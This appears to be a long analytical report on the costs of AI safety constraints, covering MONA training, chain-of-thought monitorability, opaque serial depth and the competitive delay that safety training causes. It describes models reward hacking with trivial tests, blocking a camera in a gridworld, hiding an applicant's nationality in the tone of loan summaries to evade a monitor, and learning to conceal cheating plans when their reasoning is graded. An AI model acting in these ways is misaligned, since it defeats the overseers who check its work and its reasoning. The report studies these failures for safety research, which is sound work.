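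**Writing tests.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model received a programming problem in plain language. It first wrote ten test cases, which another model scored from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. It then wrote a program, which earned up to 1 depending on how many of those tests it passed. The researchers told the model to behave like a bad programmer at the start, because it was already too good at such problems to improve much. They repeated the training ten times with each method.

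Models trained with ordinary RL learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that always had the same answer, and then programs that did little more than pass them. These models earned a higher measured reward than the MONA models, but the MONA models' programs did much better on thorough held-out tests.

A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model must write tests and then a program that counts the vowels in a word. Ten tests that use only words without vowels are all correct, and a program that always returns 0 passes them all. The tests and the program each earn 1, for a total of 2. Varied tests also earn 1, but a program that actually counts vowels might pass only 70% of them, for a total of 1.7. Ordinary RL credits the choice of tests with the total, so it reinforces the trivial ones. MONA credits that choice only with the 1 that either set of tests earns,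 so training does not favor the trivial set. The model goes on to improve its program against tests that can detect errors, and its measured reward is lower because those tests are harder to pass.

In one experiment, a model had to decide on loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. It first rewrote each application while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality, and then decided from the rewritten version alone. To give the model an incentive to use nationality, the researchers built the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality in every case but matched their cash flow in only 70% of cases.

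Over five runs, both methods learned to avoid the monitor, with average penalties below 0.002 out of 1. But the models trained with ordinary RL scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, because they had learned to encode it in the tone of the summary. In one case the summary described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with doubt. Hiding information in this way also matters for attempts to read a model's reasoning. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary RL models' performance fell sharply. The MONA models scored about as well as is possible without the nationality, and the change did not affect them.

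The last task was a gridworld with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned 1 point, each step subtracted 0.01, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. Delivering one box in 10 steps would earn 0.9 points, while blocking the camera with a box and then delivering both in 30 steps would earn 1.7. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera, but a MONA agent with accurate approval delivered one box as intended.

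The researchers also varied the horizon and the quality of the approval in this task. When they added noise to the approval, an agent with a very short horizon failed to do the job at all. A somewhat longer horizon restored good performance, and an even longer one brought back the hack. Even with a lot of noise, the agent did the job without the hack over a range of horizons. This is a small example of a constraint that can be set strictly enough to prevent the hack while still letting the agent do the job, though the task involved only two boxes.

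### What MONA leaves unsolved and what it gives up

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the test-writing task, a model could read its own tests and write a program that lists the expected answers. Flattering a user also takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough that an overseer can judge it and the model can't do unacceptable damage within it. For a very capable model, the steps might have to be very small, and somebody has to approve each one. At one minute per step, a person would need almost 17 hours to approve a task of 1,000 steps. An AI overseer would save that person's time, but the model may learn to exploit the overseer.

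The approval must also be independent of results. In the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of a model finish each application and used the outcome as the approval. The summaries again encoded the applicant's nationality, because a summary with the right tone led the frozen copy to the profitable decision. If overseers check what happened before giving approval, MONA gradually becomes ordinary RL again.

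The theorem covers only the incentives created by this stage of training. A model that learned to favor long-term schemes in earlier training could still pursue them.

The largest drawback is the loss of good ideas that overseers don't recognize. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it, so it would have been very hard to teach with MONA. In Go this loss would bring no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. When the measure of success is faulty, a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit the fault, and MONA makes both kinds hard to learn.

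Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, "because today's downside risks are limited". Developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct the reward. The researchers made an exception for cases where a developer cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and does not trust its monitor to find them. The attack on Hugging Face eighteen months later makes it harder to assume that the risks are limited, although nobody has shown that MONA would have prevented it.

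There is little sign that anyone has taken MONA further. The researchers published code for the gridworld experiment, but there appears to be no independent replication of the two language-model experiments, and no public report of a frontier developer using MONA to train its main models. The evidence for it still comes from artificial two-step tasks and a simple gridworld.

### Whether the strictest version costs the most

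At their strictest, these limits can remove much of the benefit of training. A KL penalty strong enough to prevent every new reward hack leaves the model almost as it was before RL. If no candidate model can meet a harm limit, the developer has paid for a training run and has no model to release. In MONA, the safest overseer approves only steps that would help the overseer finish the task personally, which restricts the model to plans a person could already have made.

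Short of those extremes, how much a constraint reduces performance depends more on the grader than on how strict the constraint is. A KL penalty lowered one small model's score by 8 points under a reliable rule, but prevented a loss of more than 50 points in another model whose judge was easy to exploit. HC-RLHF was stricter than Safe RLHF, yet GPT-4 preferred its responses. Models trained with MONA wrote better programs than the unrestricted models. In each of the favourable cases, either the unrestricted model was optimizing a faulty measure or the less strict method worked poorly, so the constraint sacrificed little of real value.

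Competition makes these benefits hard to act on. Developers compare training methods by the scores they can measure, and in the test-writing task the worse programs scored higher. The researchers could tell that these programs were worse only because they had held back thorough tests. MONA is meant for tasks where no overseer could write such tests, so a developer would see all of its drawbacks there and hardly any of its benefits.

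## Keeping a model's reasoning readable: what it prevents and what it costs

Keeping a model's chain of thought readable is meant to ensure that people notice if the model learns a bad plan, whereas MONA is meant to prevent it from learning one. To keep the reasoning readable, graders must not reward or punish what the model writes while it reasons, and the architecture must not let the model do most of its reasoning in latent states. These two constraints have so far conflicted with competition more directly than any other training constraint. Leading developers endorsed both as norms, then accidentally broke the rule on grading and began to test the limits of the rule on architecture.

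### Why the reasoning is readable

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a monitor, usually another AI model that reads the chain of thought, can catch misbehaviour. The first is that nearly all frontier models need to use text as working memory on hard tasks, because their Transformer architecture does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text. The second is that models learn from human writing and tend to spell out their reasoning even when they don't need to. For example, some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward.

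Necessity is the more reliable of the two reasons a model writes out its reasoning, since a model can lose a habit more easily than it can do without its working memory. But even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, the text may contain only the innocent part. Monitoring therefore protects best against harms that take long planning, such as a model copying its own weights out of the company unnoticed, and poorly against harms that take little thought.

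The rule about graders keeps the chain of thought candid. In ordinary RL for reasoning, the grader scores the final answer, and the chain of thought affects the score only through the answer it leads to. A model that learns not to admit bad intentions in its answers therefore has no such reason to leave them out of its chain of thought.

### What happens when graders punish bad thoughts

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalizing a model when a monitor spots a plan to cheat in its reasoning can teach the model to hide such plans while it continues to cheat.

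This follows from the update rule. Suppose a model repairs a program honestly in half of its attempts, and these earn 0.7 on average because some repairs fail. In another 45%, it announces that it will rewrite the test, so the grader gives it 1 and the monitor subtracts 1. In the remaining 5%, it rewrites the test without saying so and earns the full 1. The average reward is 0.4. Announced cheating earns less than this, so training makes it rarer, and the other two behaviours become more common. Silent cheating earns more than honest repair and replaces it with enough training. Before then, honest repairs increase and the monitor flags less, which looks like success.

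Training can put indirect pressure on a model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good can change how the reasoning reads. A developer can also unintentionally select for models that don't mention their cheating. If its staff use a monitor to find and repair the training tasks on which models cheat, the tasks that remain faulty are the ones on which models cheated without saying so.

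### Hacks that never appear in the text

A developer who never grades a model's reasoning can still lose the ability to detect reward hacking. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters, without grading their reasoning. They wrote one correct and one faulty reward for each of three tasks, and trained a separate copy of each model on each reward.

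In the length task, the prompt set a word limit, but the faulty reward went only to answers that exceeded it. In the judging task, the model compared two answers that people had liked equally, and the faulty reward favoured the one written by Google's Gemini over the one by Claude. In the coding task, the faulty reward went to programs that passed some but not all of the tests.

The models trained on faulty rewards ended up hacking in 87% of their responses on average, versus 5% for the others. A monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. Some models wrote up to three times the permitted number of words after reasoning mainly about how to stay within the limit. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A more capable monitor caught more hacks in the length and coding tasks but none in the judging task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model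 had written an answer.

Yan and Hewitt attribute this to the model reasoning about its prompt, which does not describe the reward. The update can strengthen a tendency to exceed the word limit even if the model never mentions that tendency. When they removed the limit from the prompt so that the reward no longer contradicted the prompt, monitorability stayed low on average.

Their remedy is to get the model to describe its reward. They saved responses and scores from the first training run and asked another language model to guess what the reward favoured. They kept whichever of eight guesses most improved an untrained model's score when added to the prompt. They then trained again from the beginning. For half of the attempts, they put this description in the prompt but trained the model to give the same response without it, so it learned to state the description unprompted. One model trained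 this way wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution".

The table gives averages over the three models. The score is the share of responses that the monitor flags from the model with the faulty reward, multiplied by the share it does not flag from the model with the correct one. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

| Task | Hack rate, ordinary training | Hack rate, with remedy | Score, ordinary training | Score, with remedy |
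|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | 100% | 78% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| **Judging** | 98% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| **Coding** | 62% | 60% | 0.17 | 0.82 |

Across all tasks this score rose by 42 percentage points, and a second score, which counts only responses that hack, rose by 24 percentage points. The monitor now flagged 85% of hacks. But the models hacked almost as often as before, the monitor raised more false alarms, and the method requires a second training run. Its value is diagnostic, because a developer who reads that the model intends to write faulty code can repair the grader.

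These results count against relying on the rule alone. Yan and Hewitt used its strictest form, which is never to grade the reasoning. For hacks that need little thought, even this falls below s<sub>min</sub>, the least strictness that prevents the harm. The developer also needs accurate rewards, or something like the remedy, but monitoring is most useful when the rewards are inaccurate.

However, the experiment was harsher than real training, because its rewards were wrong on every problem, whereas a real developer's training tasks are mostly sound. The misbehaviour it tested, exceeding a word limit, also takes no planning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports more encouraging results from real training. OpenAI built 13 evaluations with 24 environments and tracked monitorability through two of its frontier RL runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and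 then changed little. OpenAI warns that these are only two data points and that much larger runs could turn out differently. Monitorability was also very low on a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals flattery, another misbehaviour that takes little thought.

### What it costs to leave the reasoning alone

The rule against grading the chain of thought keeps a developer from training for some things it may want, such as shorter reasoning, so it may be more expensive to follow than it looks. Korbak and colleagues count a penalty for length as direct supervision, and OpenAI lists limits on length among the ways RL could harm monitorability. If such a penalty could shorten the reasoning by 30% without making the answers worse, a developer that refused to use it would pay about 43% more for reasoning than a rival that did.

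The rule also forbids teaching a model to reason safely by scoring its steps. Korbak and colleagues think such training might improve alignment enough to justify a small loss of monitorability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also allows for this possibility in its January 2026 brief. The forum does not recommend that companies show the raw reasoning to the public, because they would then want to tidy it up. If companies withhold it, customers can't use it to see where a model went wrong.

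### Lapses by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI describes the chain of thought as a private space in which a model can think what it likes without being punished. Both OpenAI and Anthropic treat exposing the chain of thought to a grader as an error, though both have done it.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists three incidents at Anthropic. A miscommunication affected Claude Opus 4. A technical error then let graders see the reasoning in a small number of Opus 4.6's training episodes, mostly near the end. Anthropic reported the largest incident in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic had exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function, and the same fault had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed.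 Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after the earlier technical error.

The subject came up again in the company's August risk report. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a September commentary, says the exposure described there affected several per cent of all runs and did little apparent damage at current levels of capability.

Exposing 8% of the reasoning to a grader puts only weak pressure on the model, but that pressure may consistently discourage it from stating plans to cheat. If the grader deducts a full point whenever it reads such a plan, and sees 8% of them, stating a plan lowers the score by 0.08 points on average. Nothing offsets that loss if cheating silently otherwise earns the same score. The harm depends on what the grader was looking for and how long the training lasted.

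OpenAI investigated its accidental grading of chains of thought and concluded that it was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed, saying that the evidence removed 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have added.

There is no sign that either company broke the rule to gain an advantage. The lapses instead point to the work of checking a large, constantly changing training system for places where the reasoning accidentally affects the score. Estimates of the alignment tax tend to leave out this work, and a company in a hurry will do it less carefully.

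### Measuring how much a model can do out of sight

The rule about architecture requires a measure of how much reasoning a design allows between readable points. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of calculations a model can perform without passing through something people can read. Each calculation may combine at most two numbers, and calculations that can run in parallel count as one step.

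One of their examples is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer takes four steps: one to multiply four numbers by their weights, two to add the products (first in pairs, then the two sums), and one to replace a negative result with zero. The output multiplies four numbers by their weights and adds the products, which takes three steps. The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

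Suppose this network runs ten times in a row. If it writes a readable word after each run and starts the next run from that word, the longest hidden chain is still 9. If it instead passes its internal numbers directly to the next run, the chain grows to 90.

Strictly, the measure refers to the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is generally impractical, so researchers calculate an upper bound from the network as its designers built it. For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, with 27 billion parameters, the bound is

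$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

where T is the number of tokens, the pieces of text that the model handles. At the maximum length this comes to 11,662. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, has a bound of 4,490. A model 27 times as large can thus do about 2.6 times as much hidden serial work.

Changes in design affect the depth far more than changes in size. The table shows how the depth grows with the number of layers L, the number of values D in each internal state, and the number of tokens T. The last column gives the depth, ignoring constant factors, for L = 50, D = 4,096 and T = 131,072, with 1,000 latent reasoning steps where they apply.

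| Design | Depth grows in proportion to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Transformer that reasons in text** | L(log T + log D) | 1,450 |
| **Recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from token to token** | (L + T) log D | 1.6 million |
| **Transformer with a latent chain of thought** | L × latent steps × (log T + log D) | 1.45 million |
| **Any model with a lasting memory that people cannot read** | No limit | No limit |

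Efficiency and readability do not always conflict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also tested a mixture-of-experts model, a common design that saves money by using only part of the network for each token. Their automatic calculator gave it a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for a Gemma 3 model of similar working size. A lower depth means that less hidden reasoning is possible, but the measure doesn't show how much takes place, and somebody has to decide what counts as readable.

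### DiffusionGemma

The choice of what counts as readable can greatly change a model's measured opaque serial depth. DiffusionGemma, a model Google released in 2026, fills a block of text with random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, instead of writing one token after another. Each round passes both draft tokens and lists of numbers to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model on which Google based it, but only 1.1 times if the drafts count as readable.

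To find out which figure was fairer, they restricted the numbers passed between rounds to the few tokens to which the model assigned the highest probabilities. Keeping only tokens with a probability above 3% did not lower the model's scores on coding, mathematics and science tests. More than 85% of those tokens were guesses at the final text, or close to it, so a person could mostly make sense of them. DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 on OpenAI's monitorability tests.

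The model sometimes reasons in ways that its final text doesn't show. Engels and colleagues asked it to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. When it succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the later numbers, and then replaced it, so the digit was visible only in the drafts.

So a design that appears to have a lot of hidden depth can still be readable, and a ban on everything except word-by-word text would have ruled out this design for little benefit. But Engels and colleagues warn against assuming that future latent models will also be readable. DiffusionGemma's design pushes the numbers it passes along towards the numbers that stand for words. A different design, or a lot of RL on final answers, might remove that resemblance.

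### The monitorability tax as measured

OpenAI's study comes closest to measuring what developers give up to keep reasoning readable. OpenAI trained a family of models, gave them all the same RL tasks, and varied how long each one reasoned. The computing power used for the models' initial training varied by a factor of about 100. A larger model does more work inside the network for every token it writes, which leaves less for a monitor to read. A smaller model that reasons for longer can often match the performance of a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor.

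Suppose a large model costs $10 per million tokens and solves a problem in 2,000 tokens, for 2 cents. A smaller model costs $2 per million tokens but needs 15,000 tokens to do as well, for 3 cents. A developer that chooses the smaller model pays 50% more for reasoning it can monitor better. If it spent the 3 cents on the large model instead, that model could reason for 3,000 tokens and would probably do slightly better than the small one.

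OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for both the extra computation and the small drop in capability when computation is held equal. It charts the trade-off and calls the drop small, but its summary gives no percentage. A government would need that percentage to apply Delaney and colleagues' rule for choosing between promises, laws and treaties. The study also leaves out waiting time, which matters to customers if the smaller model takes longer to finish, and OpenAI trained each model only once.

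Developers can make a model somewhat easier to monitor while giving up much less. OpenAI found that asking a model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", gave the monitor more evidence. Most of that evidence came from the reasoning behind the model's reply, and the reply alone revealed less. Developers can reserve such questions for cases that look suspicious instead of asking them on every task.

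### What latent reasoning might gain

The tax is what developers give up by keeping reasoning in text under present designs. How tempted they are to abandon text altogether depends on how much better latent reasoning could be, and public evidence on that is limited.

The main argument for switching away from readable reasoning is that text discards information. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' mixture-of-experts model has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so each token carries at most about 17 bits. Its internal state holds 2,048 numbers, or roughly 33,000 bits at 16 bits per number. However, much of the discarded information may be useless, and reducing a thought to words may help correct errors.

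The arguments against switching to latent reasoning are mostly practical. Models begin by learning from human text, which contains worked reasoning in words but none in latent states. Engels and colleagues describe reasoning in natural language as a strong local optimum, meaning small departures from it make a model worse, even if a very different method would be better. A Transformer can also train on every token of a passage at once, but a network that carries a hidden state from token to token generally has to process them in order, which slows training. Developers also use readable reasoning to find out why a model fails. Early latent methods such as Coconut had unimpressive results on standard tests, and researchers tried them only on fairly small models.

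In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured how much models can do without writing any reasoning. They gave 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), questions from 43 benchmarks and made them answer immediately. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. That length has doubled roughly every 373 days, with an uncertainty range of 167 to 691 days.

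With written reasoning, the comparable figure for software tasks has doubled every 182 days. Over four years, that is about a 260-fold increase, compared with about 15-fold at the rate without written reasoning. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. Having to write out their reasoning has evidently not held models back much. A developer could still use the same figures to gauge how much it might save if latent states could replace written reasoning at a lower cost.

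The trend also weakens monitoring even if the architecture stays the same. Ward and colleagues project about 7 minutes of unwritten reasoning in 2028 and 25 minutes in 2030. Three minutes may be enough for a model to judge whether it is being tested, but probably not to work out a long-term plan for gaining power. A rule that keeps today's architecture will therefore protect less each year, and developers who want the same protection will have to tighten it.

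### GPT-6 Astra

The rule about architecture was first seriously tested in September 2026, when The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, uses recurrent depth, in which a model runs its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), the method can considerably reduce the computing power each prompt requires, at a time when businesses are complaining about the price of the best models. It also means that part of the reasoning never appears in words. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

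The step may be smaller than that suggests. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains that the loops do not build up a hidden state over a whole task, and that adding more loops eventually stops helping. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, clarified Astra's hidden depth, and the article infers that OpenAI probably limited the loops to keep that depth fairly close to existing models'. Running every layer three times would roughly triple opaque serial depth, whereas a latent chain of thought of 1,000 steps would multiply it by about 1,000. Sebastian Raschka adds that loops do not in themselves suppress written reasoning, though they may let a model write less of it, as making the model larger also does.

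Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that Pachocki called the reporting "confused" but did not deny that OpenAI had used recurrent depth.

OpenAI's tests are better evidence than the argument over architecture. In its safety documentation for Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also reports that Astra is less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

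This is roughly what the distinction between necessity and propensity predicts. A model can leave its reasoning unwritten on tasks it can do without writing, and there are more and more of these tasks. *Astra is hard to monitor* attributes the decline since Sol to two abilities, doing more without a chain of thought and controlling what goes into it. It quotes Pachocki, who admits that the ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing", although he still makes it OpenAI's main bet. None of this shows how much of the decline comes from recurrent depth. OpenAI could find out by training otherwise identical models with different numbers of loops and giving them the same evasion tests.

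According to TNW (2026), Pachocki said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" and blamed the press for starting one. An exaggerated report can still start a race, because rivals respond to the advantage they think OpenAI has. The Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, published by Mynet, repeats a claim from The Information that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed the technique.

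TNW points out that people on both sides of the dispute had signed the joint paper fourteen months earlier. That paper recommended that developers consider whether to go ahead with an architecture whose reasoning people could not monitor, and explain their decision in the system card, the safety document published with a release. The Frontier Model Forum's brief goes a little further. It recommends that developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning until other ways of examining a model give as much insight, and suggests that they might turn down a change that makes a model slightly more capable but much harder to read. This norm, too, applies only "all else equal", so a developer could cite a large saving in computing power and adopt recurrent depth without breaking it.

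Recurrent depth also makes the rule easier to adjust than it first appeared, because a developer can add one loop at a time instead of choosing between text and latent reasoning. Regulators could set a limit on opaque serial depth, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a practical version of the measure for companies to disclose. Without a limit, developers could easily erode the rule gradually. If each new generation doubled the number of loops and rivals kept pace, no single step would look like the end of readable reasoning, but hidden depth would be 16 times as great after four generations.

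## How much delay a constraint causes

The drawbacks described so far are measured in different units. Keeping reasoning monitorable takes extra computation, MONA lowers measured reward, and Anthropic's waiting rule takes 14 days. A developer can compare them by working out how long each constraint would delay it in reaching a given level of ability, and whether that delay is longer than its lead over its rivals.

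### What safety training has cost in ability

*SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a method of safety training for reasoning models, defines the loss as a simple difference:

$$\Delta_r(\theta;\theta_0) = J_r(\theta) - J_r(\theta_0)$$

Here θ<sub>0</sub> stands for the parameters before safety training, θ for the parameters afterwards, and J<sub>r</sub> for performance on reasoning tasks. If the difference is negative, its size is the "safety tax".

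In an early case, InstructGPT got worse at translation and question answering. OpenAI recovered most of the losses by mixing ordinary text back into the training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that this did not make people like the model's answers any less.

Reasoning models have shown much larger losses. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, separately on two datasets, each with 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. Each training run made five passes through the data. The responses in SafeChain contain long reasoning before the refusal. Those in DirectRefusal, which the researchers built, all contain the same short line of thought followed by a flat refusal. The table shows the average score on three math and science tests, and the share of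 1,000 dangerous questions that drew a harmful answer.

| | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Before reasoning training** | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| **After reasoning training** | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| **With SafeChain added** | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| **With DirectRefusal added** | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at these tests than it had been before it learned to reason at length. SafeChain reduced harmful answers half as much, with less than a quarter of the loss in test performance. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so the lost ability was by far its main drawback.

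### Why other studies find smaller losses

How much capability a model loses in safety training depends heavily on how closely the safety examples resemble what it would have written anyway. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on DeepSeek32B, DirectRefusal lowered its score on the science test by 15 percentage points and SafeChain lowered it by only 1, which is two questions out of 198. SafeChain's examples came from a larger DeepSeek model, and they suspect that this similarity explains the small loss. But harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so the loss was small partly because the training changed little. A third model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points with SafeChain and gave slightly more harmful answers than before, so some of the measured loss comes with no gain in safety.

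Several methods from 2026 try to remove this waste. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrites safety examples to match the model's own style. In two comparisons, reasoning accuracy was 30.2% and 21.2% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. The model lost more accuracy when the examples were further from its usual output. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model write its own examples while the researchers steer it towards refusing. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, this gave better safety than a common form of RL, with comparable reasoning and much less training time. *SAVeR²* uses RL with rewards that can be checked automatically, and selects training examples of moderate difficulty.

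It also matters whether the training protects the model's other abilities. Huang and colleagues trained on safety examples alone, so the objective did not include solving mathematics problems. They call their procedure simplified and quote DeepSeek's report on R1, which describes a later stage of RL that trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. Their largest losses are better evidence of how much ability careless safety training can destroy than of how much a frontier developer's model would lose. Even so, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the earlier remedies it reviewed still left a slight loss.

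A lower score causes a delay only if the developer has to make up for it. Suppose doubling the computation used in training raises a score by 4 points, and safety training lowers it by 1. The developer then needs about 19% more computation to recover the lost point, since 2<sup>1/4</sup> is about 1.19.

### From extra computation to lost days

Let m be the factor by which a constraint multiplies the training computation needed for a given ability, so that 19% more means m = 1.19. The computation needed falls over time as researchers find better methods. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that it fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019 for one early milestone in image recognition.

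Suppose the requirement falls g-fold every year, and a developer can afford exactly the amount C that the unconstrained model needs today. The constrained model needs mC today and mC/g<sup>t</sup> after t years. The developer can afford it once

$$\frac{mC}{g^t} = C, \quad \text{which gives} \quad t = \frac{\ln m}{\ln g}$$

Estimates of g for language models vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation needed for a set performance halved about every eight months, which makes g about 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated g at about 6, with a range from 1 to 50.

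Chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. The two kinds of gain multiply, so for a developer with a fixed dollar budget the formula becomes ln m / ln(1.3g). The table gives the delay in days.

| Extra training computation | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 3, with better chips | g = 6, with better chips |
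|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 32 | 19 | 26 | 17 |
| **19%** | 58 | 35 | 46 | 31 |
| **100%** | 230 | 141 | 186 | 123 |

If a constraint doubles the computation needed and chips do not improve, the delay equals the time it takes for the requirement to halve. The 2024 estimate of that time ranges from 5 to 14 months, so the delay could fall anywhere in that range.

A developer with enough money and chips can avoid the delay by paying for a larger training run. A developer whose budget grows every year also catches up sooner than the table suggests, and the 2025 paper allows an estimate of how much sooner. It scores models on a single scale of ability, on which multiplying the training computation by m adds about 0.168 × ln m. The best models gained 0.55 units a year from better methods and larger training runs together. A constraint that doubles the computation needed therefore lowers ability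 by about 0.116 units, which the best models gain in 77 days. A constraint that requires 10% more computation causes a delay of 11 days.

These shorter figures apply to a developer that is increasing its spending as fast as its rivals, while the table applies to one that can't spend more. In both cases, faster progress shortens the delay because rivals cross the gap in ability in less time, but the gap is still 0.116 units.

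### How steady progress has to be

The formula treats progress as smooth and equally fast at every scale. In the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test whether the rate depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that it does, and that small models have gained much less than large ones. It attributes 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to replacing an older kind of network with the Transformer, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If progress comes in rare jumps, a developer that is 10% short might catch up almost immediately or only after years.

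The formula also assumes that the constrained developer benefits from new methods as much as everyone else. A rule against latent reasoning could make this assumption false if latent reasoning turned out to be the next jump. If the requirement falls threefold a year for unconstrained developers but only twofold for the constrained one, the constrained developer's delay grows by 135 days every year, even if the rule caused no delay when it was adopted.

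### The leads developers hold

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models then took the lead in turn up to June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none led for more than 98 days.

Seven weeks is shorter than a typical company's lead, because the next model to reach the top often comes from the same company. Epoch AI's later data includes scores and release dates for the leading models from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Another company took between 23 and 126 days to match each one, with a median of 96 days across the seven intervals. Small differences in score can change these intervals a lot. GPT-5.2 Pro went unmatched for 126 days, but Claude Opus 4.6 came within 0.1 points of it after 56 days, and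 that difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. According to Epoch AI, they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one unless the older model is significantly better, and the lag is six months if the open-weight model has to score higher. Even that may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models. The average gap was 8 points, and the best models have been improving by 14 points a year, which would put the lag at almost seven months.

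Epoch AI's latest general figure was still four months in the autumn, but it has since published longer lags for particular skills. Its *Open-weight models* lists 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October and about 7 months for reasoning about furniture assembly in September. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of 4 to 7 months on its own cyber tests, down from an earlier range of 6 to 10 months. Using a different general index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier.

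Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored between the leading American models of February and March, which puts it 4 to 5 months behind.

A lead of L years is used up when m = g<sup>L</sup>, so that is the largest constraint it could absorb. The last two columns show the extra training computation each lead allows, without counting better chips or larger budgets.

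| Lead | Length | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Median time one model stays at the top** | 7 weeks | 16% | 27% |
| **Median time before another company matches a leading model** | 96 days | 34% | 60% |
| **Closed models over open-weight models** | 4 months | 44% | 82% |
| **American models over Chinese models** | 7 months | 90% | 184% |

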